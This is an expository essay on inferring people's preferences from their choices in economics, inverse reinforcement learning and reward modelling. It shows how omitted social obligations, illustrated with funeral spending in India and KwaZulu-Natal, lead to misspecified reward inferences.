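# Inferring preferences from behaviour that looks irrational to an outside model

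## How preferences are inferred from choices, and what the method assumes

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists use it to study consumers, and AI developers use it to train systems on human judgements. Nobody can observe wants directly, so the modeller assumes a rule for how wants produce choices, then uses that rule to infer the wants from the choices. If the rule omits something that affects people's choices, the model wrongly attributes its influence to what they want or to how badly they choose. The usual rules omit social obligations, which are actions that a person's community or kin expect of them and may penalise them for not taking.

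Spending on ceremonies by very poor households illustrates the difficulty. In *The Economic Lives of the Poor*, Banerjee and Duflo (2007) drew on a survey of 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a poor district of Rajasthan in India, where 47% of the surveyed households lived on less than $1.08 per person per day. More than 99% of these extremely poor households had spent money on a wedding, a funeral or a religious festival in the previous year. The median household spent 10% of its annual budget on festivals. The typical poor household could have bought up to 30% more food with the money it spent on festivals, alcohol and tobacco alone.

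Udaipur's figure is the highest in the 13-country study, probably in part because its survey, unlike most of the others, asked households to count food bought for festivals. But the habit is widespread. In South Africa, 90% of households below the same line spent money on festivals.

An observer who assumes that hungry people want food above all will find it odd that hungry households spend money on festivals. The households may enjoy festivals more than the observer supposed, or they may plan badly. They may also have little choice, because neighbours and relatives expect the spending. The standard methods can represent the first two explanations but not the third.

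### One inference in three forms

The oldest form is revealed preference, from economics. In its simplest version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, option X counts as at least as good as option Y if the person picks X from some set that also contains Y. This yields a usable ranking only if the person's choices are consistent, which economists check with the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this axiom, someone who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and not X from another set that contains both.

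Choices made out of politeness can violate the axiom. In the Encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna is offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she takes nothing. When offered an apple, an orange or nothing, she takes the apple. She seems to prefer taking nothing to taking an apple in the first case, and the reverse in the second. She is consistent about not taking the last piece of fruit, but the modeller recorded the option only as "apple", without noting whether it was the last piece.

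Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same idea to sequences of actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) describe it as inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. The output is a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the modeller takes the agent to want more. To infer it, the modeller needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how the reward function produces choices. Skalse and Abate distinguish using the result to make a machine copy a skilled demonstrator from using it to learn the demonstrator's actual motives. A wrong reward function is acceptable for the first use as long as the copying works, but not for the second.

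The third form is the reward model, a network trained to score an AI system's outputs. Developers show a person two answers to the same prompt, record which one she prefers, and adjust the network until preferred answers tend to score higher. They then train the system to produce answers that score well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as IRL for language models because conversation, unlike a game, has no built-in score, so developers must construct one from human data.

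*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of inference. In both, a person chooses from a set of options, approximately maximising a reward, and the modeller infers the reward from the choice. In a comparison, the set is the two items on the screen. In a demonstration, it is everything the person could have done, which the modeller has to guess.

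### The formula

The behavioural model that links these forms is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often, though not always. For two options A and B it reads:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability that the person picks A, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of the two options, and $e$ is the constant equal to about 2.718. The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta = 0$, they pick either option with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that they pick the better one approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule for someone who accepts an average reward within some margin of the best available, with a wider margin giving a lower $\beta$.

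Reward models use the same equation, called Bradley–Terry, but omit $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the equation as the basis of their most common training objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as the binary logit model that economists have long fitted to consumer choices. The survey adds that the fitted network approximates human preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes.

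Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, and it enters multiplied by $\beta$. A difference of 2 with $\beta = 1$ therefore produces exactly the same choices as a difference of 1 with $\beta = 2$. The modeller has to fix one of the two numbers before the data can say anything about the other. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the inference is one line of arithmetic:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

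### An invented funeral

A modeller watches many households choose between a lavish and a modest funeral for a relative, and they choose the lavish one 88% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, so the modeller concludes that a lavish funeral is worth about 2 units of reward more than a modest one.

Now suppose instead that, without social pressure, the household would rather hold the modest funeral and keep the money, so its own reward difference, lavish minus modest, is −1. But a modest funeral carries a social cost of 3. Social cost means what a person expects to lose in standing, relations or help by failing to do what others expect. The numbers are made up, but participants from the Ashanti region of Ghana, in a *Qualitative study on the socio-cultural determinants of care of children*, described a real penalty of this kind, saying that the community looks down on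 a person who cannot give a dead relative a befitting funeral.

| | Others can see | Nobody can see |
|---|---|---|
| Household's own reward difference (lavish minus modest) | −1 | −1 |
| Social cost of a modest funeral | 3 | 0 |
| Total difference | +2 | −1 |
| How often the household chooses lavish | 88% | 27% |
| How often the modeller predicts lavish | 88% | 88% |

The modeller's prediction is perfect while others are watching. Without an audience, the household would choose the lavish funeral 27% of the time, but the modeller still expects 88%.

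Even unlimited data of the same kind could not single out one explanation among those considered, a problem known as a failure of identification. An own preference of −1 with a social cost of 3 fits the visible funerals exactly as well as 0 with 2, or +2 with no social cost. Private choices would settle the question here, but a funeral is public almost by definition. A modeller who saw the 27% in private choices could recover the −1 and attribute the remaining gap of 3 to being seen.

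The mistake also affects attempts to help the household. An adviser who believes the +2 will try to make lavish funerals cheaper, but the household would gain more, by its own standards, from a smaller penalty for a modest funeral.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The modeller in the example did the algebra correctly. The fault was misspecification, which means that the behavioural model, or the situation it assumes, does not match how people choose. Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is unavoidable outside very narrow domains, so it matters which assumptions the inference depends on. When choices are made under obligation, it depends on five assumptions.

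- The chooser's own reward explains the choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that most methods for aligning AI systems treat preferences as "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of society's norms. A modeller can try to save the assumption by folding the social cost into the reward. The +2 is then a correct summary of everything pressing on the household, but it no longer tells anyone what the household would do if the pressure changed.

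- The modeller knows the options and what they cost. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who notices only the expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Their simulations of a robot learning from demonstrations are a useful check on how much such errors matter. In the randomised trials the median loss was zero, so a wrong list of options often left the robot's behaviour unchanged. In the worst cases, though, the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth. The funeral modeller's list is wrong in a similar way, since it prices the modest funeral at what the coffin and the food cost and leaves out the help that neighbours will withhold.

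- Being watched makes no difference. Nothing in the formula stands for an audience. The same gap exists in AI training, where, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, annotators give their judgements under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context. Leaving the setting out does not make its effect vanish. If the funeral modeller pooled equal numbers of visible and private choices without recording which was which, the lavish share would be about 57% and the inferred difference about +0.3, a mild liking that the household has in neither setting. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on moral judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid, raises the general worry: a single reward fitted to judgements from many cultures averages over them, and the result may be a rule that none of them holds.

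- The modeller can hold other people's choices fixed. The social cost of 3 is no constant of nature. It depends on what the neighbours spend on their own dead. If the village relaxed its standard so that the penalty fell to 1, the total difference would be zero and the household would choose lavish half the time, with no change in its own preference. *Poverty and Public Celebrations in Rural India* (2001), which uses interviews and survey data from South India, gives a reason to expect such movement. It argues that celebrations serve partly as arenas for status competition, and in a competition the standard depends on what the others did last time.

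- The reward stays the same over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the assumption that preferences are "static". They add a technical point that bears directly on obligation: a standard reward function scores each moment by the situation at that moment, so it cannot easily express something like the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the situation includes the promise. A household whose neighbours paid for its last funeral owes them something at theirs. If the modeller keeps no record of the debt, the household will seem to acquire a sudden taste for other people's funerals and then lose it.

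All five assumptions are probably close enough to true for someone choosing between two brands of soap alone at home. A modeller can repair any one of them by adding a term to the model, but must then estimate another quantity from the same choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives an example from reward models, where developers cannot infer the mix of preferences among annotators who want different things from comparisons between pairs of answers. They would need rankings of three or more answers.

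### Three ways to misread an obligation

A modeller who leaves out the obligation still has to explain the lavish funerals, and the explanation will depend on which part of the model can be adjusted to fit the behaviour.

If the reward is free to take any value that fits the choices, the method infers a want where there was an obligation, which is how the +2 arises. Banerjee and Duflo give a similar reading when they group weddings and festivals with radios and televisions as entertainment. They have some evidence for this. Among the extremely poor in Udaipur, where festival spending was the highest in the study, only 11% of households owned a radio and none owned a television. In Nicaragua, many more poor households owned one or the other, and very few reported spending on festivals. But Banerjee and Duflo also notice that the urban poor spend no less on festivals than the rural poor despite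 owning far more televisions, which would be surprising if the two were substitutes. The entertainment reading also fits festivals much better than burials. *Poverty and Public Celebrations in Rural India* offers the competing account that households use celebrations to maintain their reputations and networks of obligation.

Sometimes the modeller is already sure what the household wants. Suppose he fixes the reward difference at −1, because he assumes a poor family must prefer food to a feast, and fits only $\beta$. As long as $\beta$ is not negative, the formula implies that people pick the better option at least half the time, so it cannot produce 88% for the worse one. The closest fit is $\beta = 0$, which would mean that the household chooses at random. A more sophisticated modeller would attribute the choices to a named bias, such as weak self-control, and would want to correct it.

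Banerjee and Duflo give a good reason to doubt that spending on weddings and festivals in Udaipur reflects poor self-control. A wedding or a festival takes a large sum at one time, so most households must save for it, and people who cannot resist temptation do not usually save. They describe the spending as "a strongly felt need, not a result of inadequate planning". Their survey of poor neighbourhoods in Hyderabad also supports this view. In it, 28% of the poor named an expense they would like to cut, and of those households, 44% mentioned alcohol and tobacco and only 7% mentioned festivals.

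That is decent evidence against regret, but much weaker evidence that people want the festivals for their own sake. A family that cuts its festival spending alone faces the full social consequences, so it might well leave festivals off its list even if it would welcome a cheaper custom for everyone.

The remaining error is harder to catch because it comes from improving the model. Freedman and colleagues list traits that researchers have added to make simulated choosers more human, including risk aversion, a willingness to give up some average return for more certainty. Suppose a farmer keeps cash at home, though fertiliser would pay far better on average, because a relative's death could oblige him to contribute to a funeral within days. A modeller who has a parameter for risk aversion but no variable for funerals will fit a high value to the parameter, and the fit will look good. The modeller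 may then recommend crop insurance, expecting the farmer to buy fertiliser once a bad harvest can no longer ruin him. The farmer will keep holding cash because he still needs it for funerals.

Signalling, or spending to show others something they cannot observe directly, can play the same role. *Consumption and Social Identity* (Khamis, Prakash and Siddique, 2010) compared spending on items that others notice and associate with wealth, including social functions and jewellery, across more than 36,000 Indian households. Among households with similar long-run income and composition, those from the Other Backward Castes, a disadvantaged group, spent about 9% more on such items than Brahmin and other high-caste households, while Muslim households spent about 11% less. Status signalling explained part of the pattern but could not explain the lower spending of Muslim households. Khamis and colleagues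 suggest that preferences, norms, the enforcement of norms or marriage customs might explain it. Total spending on social functions is compatible with any of these explanations.

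## What can be proved about recovering preferences from behaviour

In the invented funeral example, the modeller could have corrected his estimate by watching the household choose in private. That correction assumes that the household picks better options more often than worse ones, which he never checked. Without that assumption, nothing the household does helps him, including the funerals it chooses in private.

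### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this. In their terms, a policy is a full account of what a person would do in every situation. A planner is whatever turns the person's reward function into that policy, including all their biases and blunders. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the policy, then

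$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming the observer knows the policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

Suppose the household holds a lavish funeral whenever others can see and a modest one whenever nobody can. The proof uses policies without randomness, so the earlier example's 88% and 27% become "always" and "never". At least three pairs of planner and reward produce exactly this behaviour.

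| Planner | Reward when others can see | Reward when nobody can see |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the higher reward | Lavish 1, modest 0 | Lavish 0, modest 1 |
| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lower reward | Lavish −1, modest 0 | Lavish 0, modest −1 |
| Rule-following: lavish if seen, modest if not, whatever the reward | 0 for both | 0 for both |

An assistant trying to serve the household's reward should help it pay for the lavish public funeral if the household is rational, and talk it out of the funeral if it is anti-rational. If the household merely follows a rule, nothing the assistant does will matter to it.

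The household's behaviour cannot rule out that it is anti-rational, though nobody would take that idea seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. To prove this, they use a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. The household's behaviour is therefore consistent with any preferences.

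They also draw on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly the assistant can do because of this ignorance. Regret is the gap between the reward from a course of action and the highest reward any course could have produced. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible, so even a cautious compromise cannot guarantee less.

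Observing the same person in more environments reduces some kinds of ambiguity in IRL, but not necessarily this one. Each new observation adds a column to the table, and all three planners can produce the behaviour in it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate. It is absurd to describe a whole person as a rule-follower with no wants. But when a family buries a grandfather the way custom requires, that description may be closer to the truth than describing them as a rational household that likes display.

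### Why simplicity does not break the tie

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this approach works for inferring preferences from behaviour, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward.

If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few instructions to a program for the policy gives a program for a degenerate pair. The rule-follower's planner ignores the reward and outputs the policy. The rational household in the table gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and its planner picks the action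 with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be.

Favouring short programs also does not let the observer distinguish what the household wants from its exact opposite. The observer can take any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, including the true ones, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer.

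The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could devise a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann make the mild assumption that operations such as "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short in the language used. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem, at least for the rule-following pair.

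Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would actively select against it. They offer qualitative support for this but no proof. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They infer that any particular split between wants and errors carries information about the person who made it. For example, classifying funeral spending as a mistake may reflect where the observer grew up.

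The main result survives if the conjecture is wrong, since the sign reversal is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity.

### What it takes to break the tie

Even when no data could separate two reward functions, it matters which one the assistant uses, because acting on $-R$ undoes everything that acting on $R$ would achieve. A sceptic might object that every science has rival theories that no data could separate, and that scientists manage anyway. Armstrong discusses this comparison in the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. If two physical theories make identical predictions, an engineer can use either one, but the assistant's actions depend on which reward function it chooses.

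Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. They point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being foolish, which would be impossible if people did not already share such assumptions.

Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that people are fairly good at getting what they want. That assumption rules out the anti-rational household, but not the household that simply likes lavish funerals, which is perfectly competent. The modeller needs a further assumption, about obligation, to conclude that the household would rather hold a modest funeral and is paying to avoid a penalty. One such assumption is that choices made unobserved show what a person really wants. Many people would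 dispute that, and the household's behaviour could never show whether they were right.

Another way around the problem is to look at how the person reaches the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he will win. Someone who could observe her decision procedure would see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner. But they would have to know what each part of the procedure represents, and the parts aren't labelled in the brain. The nearest practical substitute is to ask people what they want, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

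The modeller could also start from cases where the reward is already known. Because behaviour alone cannot determine the reward, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known, or that someone can label, then training a model to infer reward directly from behaviour. Somebody must supply those rewards, and what the model learns must carry over to the cases of interest. If the known tasks are games played for money in private, for example, the training data will not show how people behave when their neighbours are watching.

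In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well the planner can be learned. They simulated agents searching a grid for valuable squares. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network had to learn how the agents planned, on the assumption that an agent plans the same way on similar grids. In one version, the network saw the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In another it saw none, but the experimenters assumed that the agents were nearly rational and first trained the network to imitate a rational agent. The score was the share of the available reward that a planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

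| What the method assumed about the planner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned, starting from near-rational | 86% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 3% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated a planner, and this lowered scores by more than learning raised them. When the agent was rational, a method that used an exact model of it scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%.

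The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Without known rewards or an assumption of competence, the method inferred almost nothing about the agents' preferences, yet it predicted their behaviour best. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted the rational agent's moves correctly 72% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for the other four methods in the table. A modeller who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have ended up with a useless estimate of the reward.

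The experiment had no human participants. Shah and colleagues also concede that assuming one planner across tasks is a strong assumption, since people probably have special habits for particular tasks. Burying the dead is likely one such habit.

### When the assumed planner is nearly right

Most modellers pick a planner and hope that it is close, rather than trying to learn it. In an example from a 2017 essay by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A model that allows for a bias towards the present never assigns that a high probability.

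Knowing the kind of irrationality seems to matter more than how irrational the person is. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compared inference from simulated people with various biases. When the observer knew which bias was present, the type of bias made far less difference to the inference than wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did.

Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors about the planner are harmless given unlimited data, using two standards of success. The weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward lead to the same best policy as the true reward, while the stronger one requires that it rank every possible policy in the same order.

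A modeller who assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard whenever the person's most frequent choice in each situation is truly the best one for them, whatever the pattern of their other choices. He meets the stronger standard only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, but his value for the rationality parameter $\beta$ can be wrong by any amount. A modeller who assumes perfect rationality is not guaranteed to meet either standard if that assumption is wrong in any way. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people trade reward against keeping their actions random. It meets the stronger standard only when the error is in the weight on randomness.

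By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model fails on a social obligation only when the obligation is strong enough to make people do what they would otherwise avoid. Take the invented household again, with its own reward difference of −1. If a modest funeral carries a social cost of 0.5, the household chooses lavish 38% of the time. The modeller infers a difference of −0.5, which is too small in magnitude but has the right sign. Once the social cost passes 1, the household chooses lavish more often than modest, and the inferred sign flips.

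#### Errors about discounting and the environment

Skalse and Abate also considered errors about the discount factor and the environment, which a modeller usually treats as background. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a person multiplies a reward for each period they must wait for it. The environment determines what follows from each action. They proved that under nearly any natural behavioural model, getting either one wrong removes the guarantee that the modeller will correctly infer even the best course of action.

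The reason lies in an ambiguity that remains when the modeller has everything correct. Take any reward function and give each situation $s$ an arbitrary bonus $\Phi(s)$, which the person receives on entering the situation and hands back on leaving it:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $s'$ the situation it leads to. Over any sequence of actions, the bonuses cancel except for a starting term that the person cannot affect, so $R$ and $R'$ produce identical behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, for a standard noisily rational model, behaviour alone determines the reward only up to such bonuses, even when the planner, discount factor and environment are all known.

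The cancellation works only with the right discount factor. If the modeller uses $\tilde\gamma$ instead, each step leaves a remainder of $(\gamma-\tilde\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$, which can be arbitrarily large because the bonuses can be. A household that gives 8 units to a neighbour's funeral this year and expects 10 units of help next year gains 1 unit by giving if its discount factor is 0.9. A modeller who assumes 0.8 calculates a gain of zero and has to explain the gift by a liking for giving worth 1 unit. If the expected help were worth 100 units, the same error would create a liking worth 10.

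The 2023 paper could only classify an inferred reward as equivalent to the true one or not, so it left open whether a small error about discounting does only a little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) introduced a measure of distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. Two rewards 0.5 apart are almost unrelated, and for the standard behavioural models Skalse and Abate could not guarantee a distance below that, however small the error in the discount factor or the environment.

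They found the same fragility when the person's behaviour departs slightly from the assumed model. A household with a reward difference of +0.01 chooses lavish 50.25% of the time, and one with −0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time. These households behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, so a tiny disturbance in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. The measure ignores the size of the reward difference because an assistant that maximises the inferred reward will pursue a difference of 0.01 just as strongly as a difference of 100. Mistakes about nearly indifferent households therefore still matter.

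These worst-case results prove that the inference goes badly wrong for some reward function, but they don't establish how often people have reward functions like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the list of candidate rewards might remove the bad cases, as long as the true reward stays on the list. Their 2023 paper gives an extreme example in which only a single step in the whole environment carries any reward, so an error about discounting does no harm.

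#### The case for optimism

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they too begin with a negative result. Suppose actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. Then for any set of observations, there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the modeller assumes, and whose most likely actions are the ones observed, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They construct this human by adding narrow spikes of probability to the assumed behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They note that real people are unlikely to behave this way.

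They then prove that the error is bounded under two conditions. There must be a single reward that best fits the data, and the probability of each action must be strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, the second condition means that as an option's reward rises, an action that has become less attractive does not become attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The condition can fail even in simple settings, and Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which going up is best when the reward is low or high but not in between. Where both conditions hold,

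$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times D$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the log-concavity condition holds and $D$ is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction, calculated at the true reward. A better model of people then means a smaller possible error.

Their experiments supported this result. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the size of the simulated bias. They also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash. As the assumed model moved from ideal play towards how these people played, the inferred reward steadily became more accurate. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, since the only unknown in the landing game was the position of the pad, and the players' errors came from a lack of skill.

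Skalse and Abate object to both conditions. In most real problems many rewards fit equally well, and Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity should hold. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between rewards. Doubling every reward does not change what a person wants but can produce a large distance, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together even though they represent opposite preferences.

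The invented funeral example shows how both papers can be right. With $\beta$ fixed and rewards kept within some range, it meets both of Hong and colleagues' conditions, so their bound holds. But the bound depends on $D$. At the household's true reward, the modeller would predict that 27% of its funerals are lavish, when 88% are. This gives a large divergence, about 0.83, so the bound easily allows the modeller's error of 3 units. He can't notice the error because his model fits perfectly at the reward he inferred, and he never evaluates it at the true reward.

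The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on $D$ for errors about discounting. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the limit is 40.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the optimistic results to methods that choose which environments to observe a person in. If the person acts on a reward close to the true one, the resulting loss grows only with the square of the gap, so small gaps add little loss. However, the same nearby reward has to explain the person's behaviour in every environment. If the reward depends only on the type of funeral, no single reward will explain a household that chooses a lavish funeral when others can see the choice and a modest one when they can't.

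IRL does work in some large applications, including route choice, where people rarely have to justify their decisions to relatives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of suggested routes by 16% to 24%.

### Where an omitted social cost falls

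Steinhardt and Evans list three things besides biases that a modeller can get wrong about a person: the actions open to them, the information they have, and their long-term plans. A mistake about any of these can cause a model to leave out a social penalty.

If the modeller wrongly believes that a person had an option, he will conclude that they value not taking it. The funeral modeller makes this mistake when he includes a modest funeral with no penalty among the household's options. An error about what the person knows can be just as misleading. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew this concludes that they wanted the walk. With funerals, the observer is usually the one who lacks information, since the household remembers what happened to the last family that economised.

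Of the three problems, long-term plans are probably the most serious for obligations that run over years. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boredom predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that has the goal right but a few details wrong may score lower and be rejected. The same problem arises with a household that contributes to its neighbours' funerals for a decade before it needs their help. Records also tend to be snapshots of many people, with few long histories of anyone, so a survey of one year's spending will record the contributions but usually miss the help that comes back.

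In Skalse and Abate's terms, a modeller who leaves out the social cost may be wrong about either how the household chooses or its environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that assuming Boltzmann rationality is safe exactly when the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational chooser with a slightly altered reward. The household under pressure behaves like such a chooser, but the change in its reward is not slight. It chooses as though its reward were its own plus the social cost, and the modeller's error is the distance between those two rewards. If the household's own reward difference between the two funerals is −1 and the social cost is 3, he ranks the funerals backwards, and the distance is 1, the maximum. If he instead thinks of the penalty as something that happens later, when the neighbours stay away, he has the environment wrong, and no error of that kind is small enough to be safe.

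Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute the apparent randomness of choice to circumstances that the chooser knows and the observer does not. Social pressure to hold a lavish funeral is one such circumstance, but the standard models do not treat it as noise. They assume that hidden influences favour each option equally often, and this pressure always favours the lavish funeral. The fitting procedure therefore attributes its effect to the reward.

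More data will not remove this error either, though it does shrink some errors. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), an observer infers rewards from someone who is still learning which of several options has the highest reward. If the observer is wrong about how uncertain that person was at the start, the error is largest early on and generally shrinks, because the person's own experience gradually outweighs their starting beliefs. A social penalty does not fade in this way, because the household faces it again at every funeral.

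The output also doesn't show when the inferred reward is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not follow the assumed decision model, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own. Such methods resolve the ambiguity about bonuses with a convention, such as fixing the reward of one "anchor" action. If the modeller anchors on the modest funeral and sets its reward to zero in every situation, he rules out the possibility that a modest funeral has a lower reward when people are watching. The lavish funeral then gets a reward of +2 in public and −1 in private, which looks like a taste for showing off.

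*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives a more exact idea of what data would help. It studies a follower who reacts to a leader and whose reward has several components of unknown weight. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies cannot recover the weights if there are at least as many of them as the follower has options. Suppose a household chooses between two types of funeral, and the observer doesn't know how much weight it gives to its own taste or to the village's opinion. With two unknown weights and only two options, the observer cannot recover the weights. He needs to see the household choose when a third type of funeral is available, or when the village behaves differently.

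*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that an observer who watches the same person in different groups can discard any candidate reward that explains the person's behaviour in one group but not in another. If the groups differ enough, the observer can determine the person's own reward up to a constant in each situation, and in the best case three groups are sufficient. The proof assumes that the observer already knows how much each person cares about the others, and that everyone is noisily rational and responds correctly to everyone else. A family that moves from its village to a city might provide the comparison if its own wishes stay the same and it loses contact with the relatives it left behind.

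Even perfect comparisons might not be enough to recover preferences. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, but most people who knew him would say he was addicted. Similarly, some households might hold the lavish funeral even with nobody watching, because they learned long ago that it is what one does. Varying the audience would then reveal no social penalty, and the modeller would record the effect of the old expectation entirely as a preference.

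## Funerals in KwaZulu-Natal: spending to a standard that others set

Researchers who study real funerals can see the bills, the debts and some facts about the family, but not how much a household wants a lavish funeral or how much it fears its neighbours. In *Paying the Piper*, Case, Garrib and colleagues (2008) gathered such records for 3,751 people who died between 2003 and 2005 in northern KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, and used them to test a model in which the community decides how large a funeral should be.

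The area includes a township and rural land under a tribal authority. A research centre there visits about 11,000 households every six months. At least six months after each death, a nurse interviewed the dead person's main carer about the illness and the cost of the funeral. AIDS caused 48% of the deaths, and the average age at death was 38.

### What the funerals cost and who paid

The average funeral cost 4,273 rand, and the average adult funeral cost about 4,700 rand. More than half of the money went on food. By custom, the immediate family feeds the mourners for as long as they stay, and slaughters a cow when a man dies or a goat when a woman dies. A cow cost about 2,000 rand.

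| Item | Share of funerals with this expense | Average over all deaths (rand) |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 95% | 1,382 |
| Groceries | 97% | 1,084 |
| Coffin | 71% | 858 |
| Transport | 69% | 318 |
| Tent | 58% | 317 |
| Blankets | 98% | 266 |
| Clothing | 73% | 82 |
| Other | 11% | 64 |

These figures exclude anything a funeral policy supplied directly, such as a coffin. They add up to slightly more than the average total because some carers did not know about every item.

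Case and colleagues describe an adult's funeral as costing "a year's income", by which they mean the median income of one Black South African, about 400 rand a month or 4,800 a year. The average household in the area had between seven and eight members. If each had that median income, the household would receive about 36,500 rand a year, and the funeral would take about 13% of it, or nearly seven weeks' income. The real share was probably higher, since only a third of the adults living in the area worked for money, but it was still well below the household's full annual income.

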